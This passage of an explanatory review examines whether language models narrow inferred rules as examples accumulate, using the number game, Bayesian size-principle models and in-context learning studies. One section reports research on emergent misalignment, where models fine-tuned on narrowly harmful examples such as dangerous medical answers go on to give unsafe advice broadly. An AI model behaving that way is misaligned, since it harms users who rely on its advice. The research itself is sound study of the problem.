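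The solutions also give the answer before the reasoning. A model that copied this format would answer yes or no before writing any reasoning, so the written reasoning can't be what improved GPT-4o's answers. More likely, the solved problems showed it that the program in this game follows a single describable rule and that the player should look for it. People playing the game seem to understand that from the question alone.

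But naming one rule and applying it is different from weighing several rules. With the solved problems, GPT-4o said yes to 11 percent of the number questions, less than half as often as people did. An exact size-principle learner also says yes less often than people, so this figure doesn't show whether GPT-4o was applying one rule or weighing several.

### Newer models

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the city game or the smallest-rule measure on newer ones. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) included the number game among 258 psychology experiments that they gave to newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they scored how closely the answers matched people's, not whether the models narrowed their rules as examples accumulated.

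A rerun with newer models might give a different result. GPT-4o needed only two solved problems to start narrowing, and many newer models reason in writing before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. They might list the candidate rules as they reason, which would make the bare question similar to the property prompt.

A reasoning model might equally start out too narrow. When Bazigaran and Sohn gave the number game to o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and showed it a single number, it accepted little beyond that number, so it had almost no room to narrow.

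## Do language models weigh several rules or commit to one?

A learner can narrow a rule only while it still gives some weight to a broader one, so it matters whether language models consider several rules at once. When o1-mini accepted little beyond the single number it had seen, it might have been weighing several rules and answering cautiously, or have adopted one rule that covered very few numbers. In a study presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, Bazigaran and Sohn tried to distinguish these possibilities by fitting different kinds of Bayesian learner to its answers.

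For each of the 255 sets in Bigelow and Piantadosi's dataset, they asked o1-mini a yes-or-no question about every number from 1 to 100. They repeated this ten times, for 255,000 questions in total, and compared the model's share of yes answers with the share of people who said yes.

A second example changed o1-mini's answers a good deal. Given 70 and 15, it found a rule that fits both, as people did. When the examples were 10 and 3, which lie close together, people's acceptance fell gradually with distance from the examples, but o1-mini's did not. People's answers were about equally close to a Bayesian model's at every list length, and o1-mini's were about as close as people's by four examples.

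### Taking the Bayesian learner apart

The Bayesian model in this comparison considers mathematical rules and every interval of consecutive numbers, including intervals of just one number. Its rule bias is the share of the prior probability that goes to the rules, which split it equally, and the intervals share the rest. A learner with a rule bias of 1 therefore considers only rules. Bazigaran and Sohn started the rule bias at 0.5 and searched for the best-fitting value, which was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini.

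They also built three simplified versions of the model. One drops the size principle, as Tenenbaum's SIM does. Another drops hypothesis averaging and answers using only the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. The last drops both averaging and the prior, so it answers using only the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable.

To score each version they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones that don't overlap. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is

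½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

For scale, suppose each learner spreads its yes answers evenly over the numbers it accepts. The divergence between a learner who accepts the multiples of five and one who accepts the multiples of ten is then 0.31. If the second learner accepts only 15, the divergence is 0.86.

| Version of the Bayesian learner | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
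|---|---|---|
| Full model, rule bias 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, best-fitting parameters | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Single best hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Single best hypothesis, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The two columns show nearly opposite patterns. Without averaging, the model predicts people much worse and o1-mini slightly better than the model with a rule bias of 0.5 does. Removing the prior as well makes its predictions even worse for people and even better for o1-mini. So o1-mini's answers look most like those of a learner that commits to one hypothesis and ignores how plausible it was beforehand.

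The fit is still not close. Even the best version differs from o1-mini by 0.42, which is more than the difference between the multiples of five and the multiples of ten, and a different kind of learner might fit better. Bazigaran and Sohn point out that their model contains only basic mathematical rules, so o1-mini may have been using more complicated ones.

### Why a learner without a prior stays on one number

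The version without a prior does not generalize from one example because the likelihood, 1/|h|ⁿ, is highest for the smallest hypothesis that contains the example. After the example 15, the likelihood is 1/50 for "odd numbers", 1/20 for "multiples of five" and 1/10 for "numbers ending in 5". It is 1/2 for the interval 14 to 15 and 1, the maximum, for the interval that contains only 15. The version without a prior is therefore Tenenbaum's MIN learner with intervals added.

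The prior prevents this in the full model. Suppose half the prior is spread over 33 rules, four of which include 15 (odd numbers, multiples of three, multiples of five and numbers ending in 5), and the other half over the 5,050 intervals. The interval containing only 15 has the highest likelihood, but it is one of thousands sharing half the prior, so it gets only 1.4 percent of the posterior.

Caution about saying yes wouldn't produce o1-mini's answers either, at least with a prior like the one that fits people. Suppose a learner has a rule bias of 0.9, averages over all its hypotheses, and says yes only to numbers that are more likely than not to fit. After seeing 15, it would accept the ten numbers ending in 5.

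A second example makes the smallest set much larger. For 70 and 15, the interval has 56 members and the multiples of five have 20, so a learner with no prior goes from accepting one number to accepting twenty. From then on, its answers are often close to those of an averaging learner, because after three or four examples the averaging learner has also put most of its weight on one small hypothesis. This fits how o1-mini caught up.

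The fitted rule bias of 1 is harder to reconcile with this account. A learner with that bias considers no intervals, so it can't adopt "15 and nothing else", which is an interval of one number. A bias of 1 fit the full model best, but that model describes o1-mini poorly after one example, so the value probably reflects the longer lists. It is plausible for those lists, since o1-mini found rules readily and showed none of the gradual slope that intervals produce.

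A learner that follows the size principle should accept fewer numbers as consistent examples arrive, but o1-mini accepted almost no numbers after one example and every number that fit a rule after several. Although dropping the principle from the model gave the worst fit to o1-mini (0.65), this doesn't show that o1-mini follows it. Without the principle, the model spreads its answers over dozens of numbers after one example, so any learner that favors small sets would produce the same result.

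### What the human scores can show

The model without the size principle fits people's answers (0.33) almost as well as the best-fitting full model (0.30), and slightly better than the full model at a rule bias of 0.5 (0.36). These judgments therefore provide little evidence about whether people use the size principle.

The human scores seem to be much stronger evidence of averaging, since the single-hypothesis version fitted people so badly (0.60). However, each human score is an average over at least nine people, and a group whose members disagree can produce the same average as one undecided learner. A model that answers the same question ten times is more like one person answering ten times. So the comparison shows that o1-mini's answers vary less than those of a group of people, but not that each person weighs more hypotheses than o1-mini does.

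Ellis's system, which lists candidate rules and weighs them, needed 50 to 100 rules to match the average of Tenenbaum's eight participants. Ellis infers that each person might need to consider only a couple of dozen, since a group can cover many rules even if each member considers few.

### Three odd numbers

The newer models tested in Wu and colleagues' CogGym collection also seem to commit to one rule, but a broader one. In one published example, an unknown program has produced 15, 39 and 35. Two of 11 people thought it likely to produce 41 next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered ten times and said yes every time, explaining that 41 is odd like the earlier numbers. Wu and colleagues conclude that people weigh the rule "odd numbers" against groupings by closeness, such as numbers in the teens and thirties, while the models adopt the first compact rule that fits.

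The size principle favours the narrower reading, the interval from 15 to 39. The interval has 25 members and there are 50 odd numbers, so each example favours the interval by 2 to 1, and the three together by 8 to 1. A learner without a prior would choose the interval and reject 41. The thirty yes answers are therefore the opposite of what the best-fitting version of o1-mini would give.

The prior instead favors "odd numbers". At a rule bias of 0.5, it splits its probability evenly between 33 rules and 5,050 intervals, so "odd numbers" starts out 153 times as probable as any particular interval. After three examples, it is still 19 times as probable as the interval from 15 to 39. But 930 intervals contain all three examples, and together they are nearly 6 times as probable as "odd numbers". At a rule bias of 0.9, "odd numbers" is about 1.5 times as probable as those intervals combined.

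The table gives the probability that each number fits the rule after 15, 39 and 35, for four learners.

| Number | Commits to "odd numbers" | Commits to the smallest set | Averages, rule bias 0.5 | Averages, rule bias 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 87 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The number 41 is a poor test of hedging because it is odd and so close to 39 that most of the surviving intervals include it. A learner that weighed every rule and interval would also say that 41 probably fits. The people's answer differs from that learner's, perhaps because they had a grouping in mind that the model lacks. For example, "numbers from 10 to 19 and from 30 to 39" has 20 members, so the examples favour it over "odd numbers" by nearly 16 to 1, and it excludes 41.

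Testing 24 and 87 would better distinguish a model that commits to one rule from one that averages over several. A model that had committed to "odd numbers" would reject 24 and accept 87, while one that averaged would be unsure about at least one of them. The best evidence that the three newer models committed to one rule in this case is that the reason they gave mentions only one. This is moderate evidence at most, because the prompt asked for a brief reason, and a model that had weighed several rules might still mention only the leading one.

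Giving the same answer ten times is also weak evidence that a model has committed to one rule. If a model gives 41 a 0.88 probability of fitting and reports whichever answer is more probable, it will say yes every time. Across their whole collection, Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people. GPT-5.2's answers had 72 percent of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 percent and Claude Opus's 10 percent.

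The results were different when they told the models to estimate how a group of people would split. In text experiments, the typical distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro's distribution and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 when they built the distribution from repeated answers and 0.11 when the model stated it outright. So a model can have a fair idea of the alternatives people would consider while its own answers show only one of them. But a model can predict that others will disagree without being unsure itself, and its prediction might come from having read a great deal about how people disagree.

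### How typical the case is

Wu and colleagues chose the case by searching for questions on which the strongest models depart furthest from a clear human majority, and they call such cases illustrative rather than representative. Overall, the models differed less from people. For each experiment, Wu and colleagues computed R², here the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's. On the text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 0.59, compared with 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.51 for GPT-5.2 and 0.52 for the older GPT-4o. Random answers would score 0.07, and two halves of the human participants agree with each other at about 0.93.

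The number game might be in these models' training data, since it appears in textbooks and its human answers are public. To check for contamination, Wu and colleagues stripped the identifying details from 175 experiments and asked the models to name the paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Models that came closer to the right title did not reliably match people's answers better (the correlations were about 0.1). For the number 41, memory of the human data would have pushed the answers towards no, so contamination can't explain thirty yeses.

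### Letting the model propose and a formula weigh

A system that Ellis built in 2023 separates the two jobs that a learner in the number game has to do, thinking of rules and weighing them. It works in four steps:

1. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, reads the example numbers and writes up to 100 short English descriptions of possible rules, such as "the number is a power of 3".
2. Codex translates each description into a small program, and running that program on the numbers from 1 to 100 gives the rule's members.
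3. A Bayesian formula multiplies each rule's prior by a likelihood that contains the size principle, along with a small allowance for noise.
4. The system judges each number by hypothesis averaging.

The prior came from a second language model or from a small network that Ellis tuned on human ratings. The tuned version fitted the ratings of Tenenbaum's participants very closely, and the untuned one fitted them fairly well. The fit was poor when Codex proposed rules without seeing the examples, because few of its guesses related to the numbers. The fit was also much worse when the system wrote its rules in Python code instead of English.

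He gave the same task to GPT-4 without the formula. The prompt listed four sample concepts, two of them ranges such as "between 30 and 45", and asked for a one-word answer. He used the share of yes answers in ten tries as GPT-4's probability and rescaled it to match human ratings as well as possible. Even after this rescaling, he found GPT-4's judgments "decidedly different from humans". He adds that this doesn't make them wrong, since nobody can say whether 30 belongs to the same concept as 60.

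The contrast suggests that language models can propose good candidate rules but don't weigh them well when they answer directly. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Codex proposed the rules while GPT-4 answered directly, and only the full system had a prior tuned on human judgments. GPT-4 is also several generations old. But replacing Codex with the weaker Llama 2 worsened the fit mainly when the system considered few rules, and with enough rules Llama 2 nearly matched Codex. So the weighing matters a lot, and a weaker model can propose the rules if the formula that weighs them is sound.

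The more recent *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) keeps this division of labour. It models people as holding a small pool of competing hypotheses, which a language model proposes and revises. It avoids reasoning models such as the o-series, which includes o1-mini, partly on the grounds that their later training teaches them to produce the one answer that earns the most reward, whereas this method needs many plausible ones. That training could explain o1-mini's behaviour only in part, since Bazigaran and Sohn found that DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also mostly failed to go beyond the examples.

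The design of language models doesn't prevent them from averaging over several rules. Lake and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian model. Even before they adjusted it to people's answers, its predictions were typically very similar to the Bayesian model's. It had learned to give the averaged answer directly, without a separate averaging step.

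### Rules learned from labelled objects

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reports much more favourable results for language models. Its task comes from an experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues ran with people. Learners see sets of one to five objects, such as a medium blue rectangle, and decide which ones are "wudsy". They see the right answers after each set, and about 75 objects in all. The 112 rules range from "blue" to "the same colour as another object in the set".

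Without further training, several models were about as accurate as people. Over the last quarter of the objects, Gemma-7B, a small Google model, labelled 84.0 percent correctly, GPT-4 81.3 percent and people 83.5 percent. A model can be as accurate as people without learning the way they do, so Loo and colleagues then trained about 2 percent of Gemma's parameters on the share of people who had called each object wudsy. On lists of objects it hadn't seen, this version explained 84.8 percent of the variation in people's answers, slightly more than the 81 percent for Ellis's system. A version trained on the correct labels was more accurate but explained only 57.6 percent.

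This seems to contradict Ellis, who found that GPT-4 explained only about 42 percent of the variation in human answers on the same task and was less accurate than people. Loo and colleagues think that different prompts or silent updates to GPT-4 may account for the difference in accuracy between the studies. The fits to human answers aren't comparable, because Gemma was trained on such answers and GPT-4 was not. The training carried over to 20 held-out rules, but it hardly helped with rules about the majority colour, which involve a concept missing from the other rules.

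This task also differs from the number game in that the objects in each set are random, and the learner finds out which ones fit the rule and which don't. Under this kind of sampling, called weak sampling, examples eliminate rules that don't fit but don't favor the smaller of the rules that remain, as the size principle requires. A model could therefore match people perfectly on this task and still never narrow a rule in the number game.

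In one experiment, Loo and colleagues told GPT-4 to state the rule it had inferred and then label the next objects. For the simpler rules, 96.3 percent of its labels agreed with its stated rule, so it was acting on one rule at a time, at least when the prompt required it to state one. Its accuracy was lower when it had to state a rule. On the simpler rules, accuracy in the last quarter was 93.4 percent with a stated rule and 98.7 percent without one. On the rules that compare objects, it was 68.7 percent with a stated rule and 73.7 percent without one. Stating a rule may have kept GPT-4 from considering alternatives, but the changed prompt may have lowered accuracy for some other reason.

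GPT-4 often stated rules that stayed close to the examples. When the true rule was "blue or small", it ended with "small triangles or rectangles", which matched only 70 percent of the labels it had seen. When the true rule was "the same colour as another object", it ended with a list of particular shapes and sizes. Among the simpler rules, a Bayesian model found an equivalent of the true rule for 82 percent, and GPT-4 for 44 percent.

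### Too broad and too narrow

Some language models seem to generalize too broadly and others too narrowly. Given only the question, several smaller models said yes to most numbers or cities, and the newest models extended "odd numbers" to 41. o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 mostly stuck to the examples, and GPT-4 built rules from the cases it had seen.

A learner that commits to a single hypothesis can show either failure, depending on how it picks the hypothesis. The table shows how many numbers up to 100 three learners would accept, or expect the rule to cover, as they see more powers of two. The first picks the smallest rule or interval that fits, the second keeps a familiar rule until an example contradicts it, and the third averages over rules, starting with odds of 10 to 1 for "even numbers" over "powers of two".

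| Examples | Takes the smallest set | Keeps "even numbers" | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 50 | 32 |
| 16, 8 | 7 | 50 | 14 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 7 | 50 | 8.1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 7 | 50 | 7.2 |

Only the averaging learner narrows. The learner that takes the smallest set starts far too narrow, widens once, and by four examples gives nearly the same answers as the averaging learner. The learner that keeps "even numbers" never improves, because the examples are powers of two, which fit that rule. In a study that used only lists of four, the smallest-set learner would look humanlike and the "even numbers" learner would not, although both hold on to one rule.

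This account fits o1-mini and, more loosely, the newer models, but it fits the smallest models less well. No obvious rule would explain why Llama-3-8B swung between accepting nearly every number and accepting none. A model without a usable hypothesis has to fall back on a default answer, and a default of yes looks like a very broad rule while a default of no looks like a very narrow one. o1-mini's behaviour after one example could be partly a default of this kind, because a model that answers no for lack of evidence gives the same answers as one that has inferred that the rule covers only that number.

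## What in a language model's training could favour a narrower or a broader rule?

Pretraining could teach a language model something like the size principle, even though nobody programs the formula 1/|h|ⁿ into it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text, and predicting it well often depends on working out what kind of text it belongs to. Developers then usually adjust the model on smaller sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

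Suppose a web page begins "Lyon, Ghent, Turin". It might be a list of European cities or a list of cities anywhere in the world. A list of European cities is far more likely to begin this way, because there are fewer cities to choose from. A model that has learned to predict both kinds of list should therefore predict another European city, with more confidence after each one.

### The argument from text prediction

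Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed this idea to explain why GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every document comes from a hidden source, which they call a concept. One concept might produce short biographies, which run from name to nationality to occupation.
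2. A model that predicts such text perfectly has to allow for every concept that could have produced the words so far. Its prediction is therefore a weighted average:

   p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | concept, text) · p(concept | text)

In this account, the model averages over hypotheses, and each hypothesis is a concept. When a prompt contains *n* examples of one concept, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the examples multiply the weight of any other concept, relative to the true one, by exp(n · r). Here *r* is the average, over the examples, of the logarithm of each example's probability under the other concept divided by its probability under the true one. If *r* settles at a negative number for every other concept, their relative weights shrink exponentially as *n* grows, and the model then predicts as if it had been told the concept.

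The size principle is the special case in which examples are drawn at random from a concept's cases. For "even numbers" against "powers of two", each example gives r = log(7/50), or about −1.97. After four examples, exp(n · r) is about 1/2,600, the same ratio that the formula 1/|h|ⁿ gives. In Xie and colleagues' setting, the concept generates the names as well as the nationalities, so the choice of examples is itself evidence about the concept, as strong sampling requires.

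The prediction applies most directly to a model that continues a list. A yes-or-no question about 24 also requires the model to turn its expectations about the list into a judgment about whether 24 belongs. The number-game studies asked yes-or-no questions, so their weak results don't show that the same models would continue a list badly.

Prompts also differ from ordinary text. Biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so a string of examples is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still finds the right concept if each example carries more information about it than this mismatch obscures. When examples are drawn at random from a concept, the information per example is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two concepts' sizes, which is 1.97 for even numbers against powers of two but 0.22 for intervals with 10 and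 8 members. If the mismatch obscures more than 0.22 per example, the proof doesn't cover the two intervals, however many examples the prompt contains.

To test their theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Networks trained on text from only one concept didn't improve with more examples, and those trained on five concepts failed on five others. This matters for a new norm because a Bayesian learner can't find a rule to which it gives no prior probability. Most new norms combine familiar parts, such as taps and prohibitions, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might extend to new combinations if it learned the parts separately, but they didn't test this.

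Two of their results fit exact Bayesian inference less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, although order makes no difference to 1/|h|ⁿ. A network with 16 layers was also more accurate than one with 12 (85 percent against 81), although the two predicted unseen training-style text equally well, so how well a model predicts text doesn't fully determine how well it infers a rule from a prompt. The theory describes an ideal that real models only approach, though *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) calls it a prominent explanation of in-context learning.

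### Choosing the simpler of two rules

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested a related preference under more controlled conditions in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of symbols. In half of the sequences, the probability of each symbol depended only on the previous symbol, and in the other half it depended on the previous three. Any one-symbol rule can also be written as a three-symbol rule, so a sequence generated by a one-symbol rule fits both kinds.

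After training, the network used the last symbol alone on one-symbol sequences and the last three on three-symbol sequences, so it did not default to the more flexible kind of rule. The same preference appeared in linear regression, where a network had to predict a number from 10 or 20 features, half of which had no effect in the simpler tasks. When the prompt had too few examples to show whether those features mattered, the network's predictions were closer to the solution that ignored them.

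The explanation is Bayesian. With an alphabet of three symbols, a rule that predicts each symbol from the previous one has 6 adjustable probabilities, and a rule that uses the previous three has 54. The more flexible family of rules can produce many more kinds of sequence, so it gives less probability to a sequence that both families fit equally well. In a long sequence, each extra adjustable probability lowers the family's log marginal likelihood by about half the logarithm of the sequence's length.

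This is close to the size principle, except that it compares families of rules, not single rules by the number of cases each covers. A single three-symbol rule that ignores the two earlier symbols makes the sequence exactly as probable as the one-symbol rule does. The flexible family as a whole makes the sequence less probable because so few of its members ignore those symbols.

These networks learned to favour simple rules because their training data included them. A network trained only on three-symbol sequences kept using three-symbol statistics when given a one-symbol sequence, so the transformer design doesn't favour simple rules by itself.

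Deora and colleagues then gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits, each with a label. In the ambiguous prompts, every label fitted both a rule that copies the first digit and a rule that takes the majority of three other digits. When the two rules gave different labels for the next string, GPT-4 mostly followed the first-digit rule. Its answers agreed more with the majority rule when only that rule could explain the examples.

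The size principle can't explain GPT-4's choice, because the rules are the same size, each labelling 16 of the 32 strings of five binary digits as 1. Something else must have favoured the first-digit rule, and its simplicity is the obvious candidate. But the test used only one pair of rules, and copying the first digit may also be easier to carry out than applying the other rule.

### When the simpler rule is the broader one

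Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, measured simplicity across many more rules. Each prompt introduced a made-up word, "bnik", through 20 short stories. In one, Alice has 10 of 15 apples, and the answer to whether she has "bnik" of them is yes. Half the answers were yes and half were no. The model then answered a new question.

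They defined a rule's complexity as the number of operators in its shortest description. "Less than 5" needs one operator, while "between 5 and 10" needs three, because it combines "more than 5" with "less than 10". They tested two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2 on 18 rules from each of five levels of complexity. Accuracy fell from 83 percent at the simplest level to 66 percent at the most complex for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and from 90 to 74 percent for the largest Qwen2.

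The correlations between complexity and average accuracy ran from −0.85 to −0.96, but each was calculated from only five averages, and the one for the largest Qwen2 wasn't quite statistically significant. The team also used only one prompt template. The experiment measures how hard a rule is to learn, not which rule a model chooses when two fit the examples.

Equally complex rules can differ in difficulty. In *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, Wang (2025) tested saved copies of K2-65B from five stages of its training on rules that used "more than" or "less than" a given fraction. "Less than" was generally harder at all five stages, though both rules have the same number of operators. People also find "less than" harder, possibly because they process it as "not more than".

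In the grammar used in these studies, simplicity can favour a broader rule while the size principle favours a narrower one. Suppose Alice can have any number of apples from 0 to 100. "Any number except 50" needs one operator and covers 100 of the 101 numbers. "Between 5 and 10" needs three operators and covers only 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the examples are 6 and 8, both rules fit. A learner that selects only by length chooses the first. By the size principle, each example favours the second by 25 to 1.

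A Bayesian learner can combine the two preferences by giving complex rules a lower prior. If each extra operator makes a rule ten times less probable, "any number except 50" starts out 100 times as probable as the narrow rule. After one example it is still 4 times as probable, but after two the narrow rule is about 6 times as probable.

Similarly, a model that prefers short descriptions might start with the outcome-based rule "no tap may be left running", because an act-based version has to add that the offender is the person who turned the tap on. The strength of this effect depends on the language used to describe the rules, since "don't leave taps running" is also short and is naturally about what the listener does.

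### Changing the weights

A tendency to say yes, like the one some smaller models showed in the number and city games, makes a rule look broad whatever the examples are. Fine-tuning can broaden behaviour in a way that depends on the examples. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, builds on the discovery that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before the discovery was published didn't expect it.

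Fine-tuning changes the weights that the model uses in every later conversation, while the effect of examples in a prompt ends with the conversation. On Xie and colleagues' account, a prompt makes the model select among concepts it already has, but fine-tuning can change those concepts and the probabilities the model assigns to them.

Fine-tuning may also remove the evidence that the size principle needs. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 6,000 medical questions with dangerous answers. The model could learn to give dangerous answers about medicine or about everything. If training scores only the answers, as is common, both rules make all 6,000 answers equally probable. The score doesn't reflect the fact that every question was medical, so the likelihood ratio between the rules stays at 1 to 1, as in weak sampling. If the learner instead treated the questions as random draws from the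 cases the rule covers, and a tenth of all questions were medical, each example would favour the narrow rule by 10 to 1.

With no evidence from size, the outcome depends on which rule the training reaches more easily, and this appears to be the broad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to steer a model towards a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fit the training data equally well and behaved better in general. They also found that the model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer them afterwards, so part of the pattern was in place before the model was trained on harmful examples.

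Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model a broad rule even when its network can represent a narrower one. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes models that learned to give unsafe medical advice and then gave unsafe advice about home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the amount of unsafe behaviour in one predicted the amount in the other, and this relationship was similar across model families, sizes and training settings. But when the researchers updated only the last three layers of the network, the model could learn the unsafe medical behaviour without it spreading to other subjects.

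What a model learned earlier also affects how far new training spreads. The experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on one task with no special instructions, then on a second task under a particular instruction. The first stage made what the model learned in the second spread further to other contexts. This somewhat resembles an overhypothesis, because earlier training changes how widely the model applies later lessons, but the proposed mechanism is different. Under that proposal, the first stage makes the model's internal state under the instruction more like its default state.

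These findings need some caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports broad misalignment from narrow training, but the effect depended on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in the length of the answers. With the lengths evened out, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

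Models can also generalize too narrowly from fine-tuning. Lampinen et al. (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, and their generalization from fine-tuning could be surprisingly narrow. Lampinen et al. improved it by expanding the training data with inferences that a model draws when it has the information in its prompt.

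This is compatible with the work on emergent misalignment, because the two measure different things. A model may pick up a general manner, such as recklessness, from its training examples and still fail to draw out the consequences of a fact in them. Fine-tuning a model on cases of a norm could therefore teach it something much broader or much narrower than the rule it would infer from the same cases in a prompt.

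### Learning what kind of rule to expect

People seem to learn from earlier rules what new rules will be like. It is less clear whether text prediction alone can teach a model this kind of general expectation, called an overhypothesis. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested this with small transformers, using a well-known example from child development. Children learn that things with the same name usually have the same shape, so after hearing one new object named, they extend the name to other objects of that shape.

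The transformers were trained on artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Here "mundi" stands for a shape, and every blicket in the text had that shape, while colours and textures varied. There were 32 such nouns, so a learner could notice that shape was consistent for each one and expect the same of a new noun.

Across 120 runs, the models always preferred the correct shape for a noun they had trained on. For new nouns in the main condition, they chose correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Cacioli concludes that the models memorized the examples without learning the general pattern.

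The main test can't support that conclusion on its own. It involved choosing which of two shapes belonged to a new noun, without first seeing an example of the noun. A learner who knew that every noun has a typical shape would still have to guess which one was right, and would also score 50 percent.

In a fairer follow-up test, Cacioli put one sentence about a new noun, "zull", in the prompt and then asked about zulls. The correct shape's average rank among the possible answers improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when he asked about a different new noun. The example had made the word for that shape more likely in general, without linking it to zulls.

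Even this result may reflect a technical obstacle. The models had never trained on the new nouns, so they represented all of them almost identically and couldn't show what they expected of zulls in particular. The problem disappeared when Cacioli gave the new nouns the representations of familiar ones. His largest model had 25.6 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than Gemma-2-9B, and its sentences followed a handful of templates, which he acknowledges may have encouraged shortcuts. The result suggests that learning to predict text doesn't automatically produce overhypotheses, but it is weak evidence about large models, which train on far more varied text.

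Variety also mattered in the earlier experiments. Xie and colleagues' networks needed text from several concepts, and Deora and colleagues' networks favoured simple rules only after training on both kinds. A model is more likely to learn what rules are generally like if its training includes many different rules.

### Training a model to update its beliefs

Developers can also train for Bayesian behaviour directly. Qiu et al. (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences stay the same throughout, so a good assistant's recommendations should improve over the rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason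 like Bayesians* reports that, without special training, language models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everybody wants the cheapest flight.

Qiu et al. fine-tuned one copy of a model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, mainly using versions of Gemma-2-9B. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with the ideal assistant about a third of the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

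| Measure | Trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations | Trained on the user's true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant | 84% | 69% |
| When it disagrees, probability it gives to the assistant's second choice | 52% | 48% |
| When it disagrees, probability it gives to the assistant's last choice | 17% | 26% |
| Correlation between its uncertainty and the assistant's | 0.61 | 0.30 |

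A model learns more from the recommendations of an ideal assistant, which are sometimes wrong, than from the user's true choices. In the early rounds, the true choice depends partly on preferences that nothing has yet revealed, so a model trained on it has to fit answers it couldn't have worked out. The ideal assistant's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, so training on it teaches the model how much to conclude from one or two observations. A model needs the same ability when it has seen only a few examples of a rule.

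Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, more accurately in the one trained on the ideal assistant. Moving that model's estimates into the other model raised its agreement with the assistant, though not to the first model's level. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either model's agreement, whereas reordering the examples did affect Xie and colleagues' networks.

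Qiu et al. conclude that the models can transfer the skill to new domains. But the flight task is another case of weak sampling, so it doesn't teach the size principle. The three flights offered don't depend on the user's preferences, so a possible preference becomes more or less probable only according to how well it predicts which flight the user chooses.

The same method could teach the size principle if the teacher followed that principle, as Tenenbaum's Bayesian model did when it was the teacher for Lake and colleagues' transformer. A language model trained this way would also learn the teacher's assumption that the examples are random draws from the cases the rule covers, even when it had to infer a norm from whatever complaints somebody happened to make.

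## Do language models narrow a new norm, and what experiment would show it?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether a language model interprets an invented norm more narrowly as it sees more examples of the same kind. Nobody seems to have run the experiments by Nichols and colleagues on language models either. In those experiments, people read about someone causing an outcome and then judged others who had let it happen.

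Most tests of language models on norms use rules that could have appeared in the training data, such as everyday manners. A few recent studies use invented rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing whether models narrow a new norm as examples accumulate.

### A newcomer in the café

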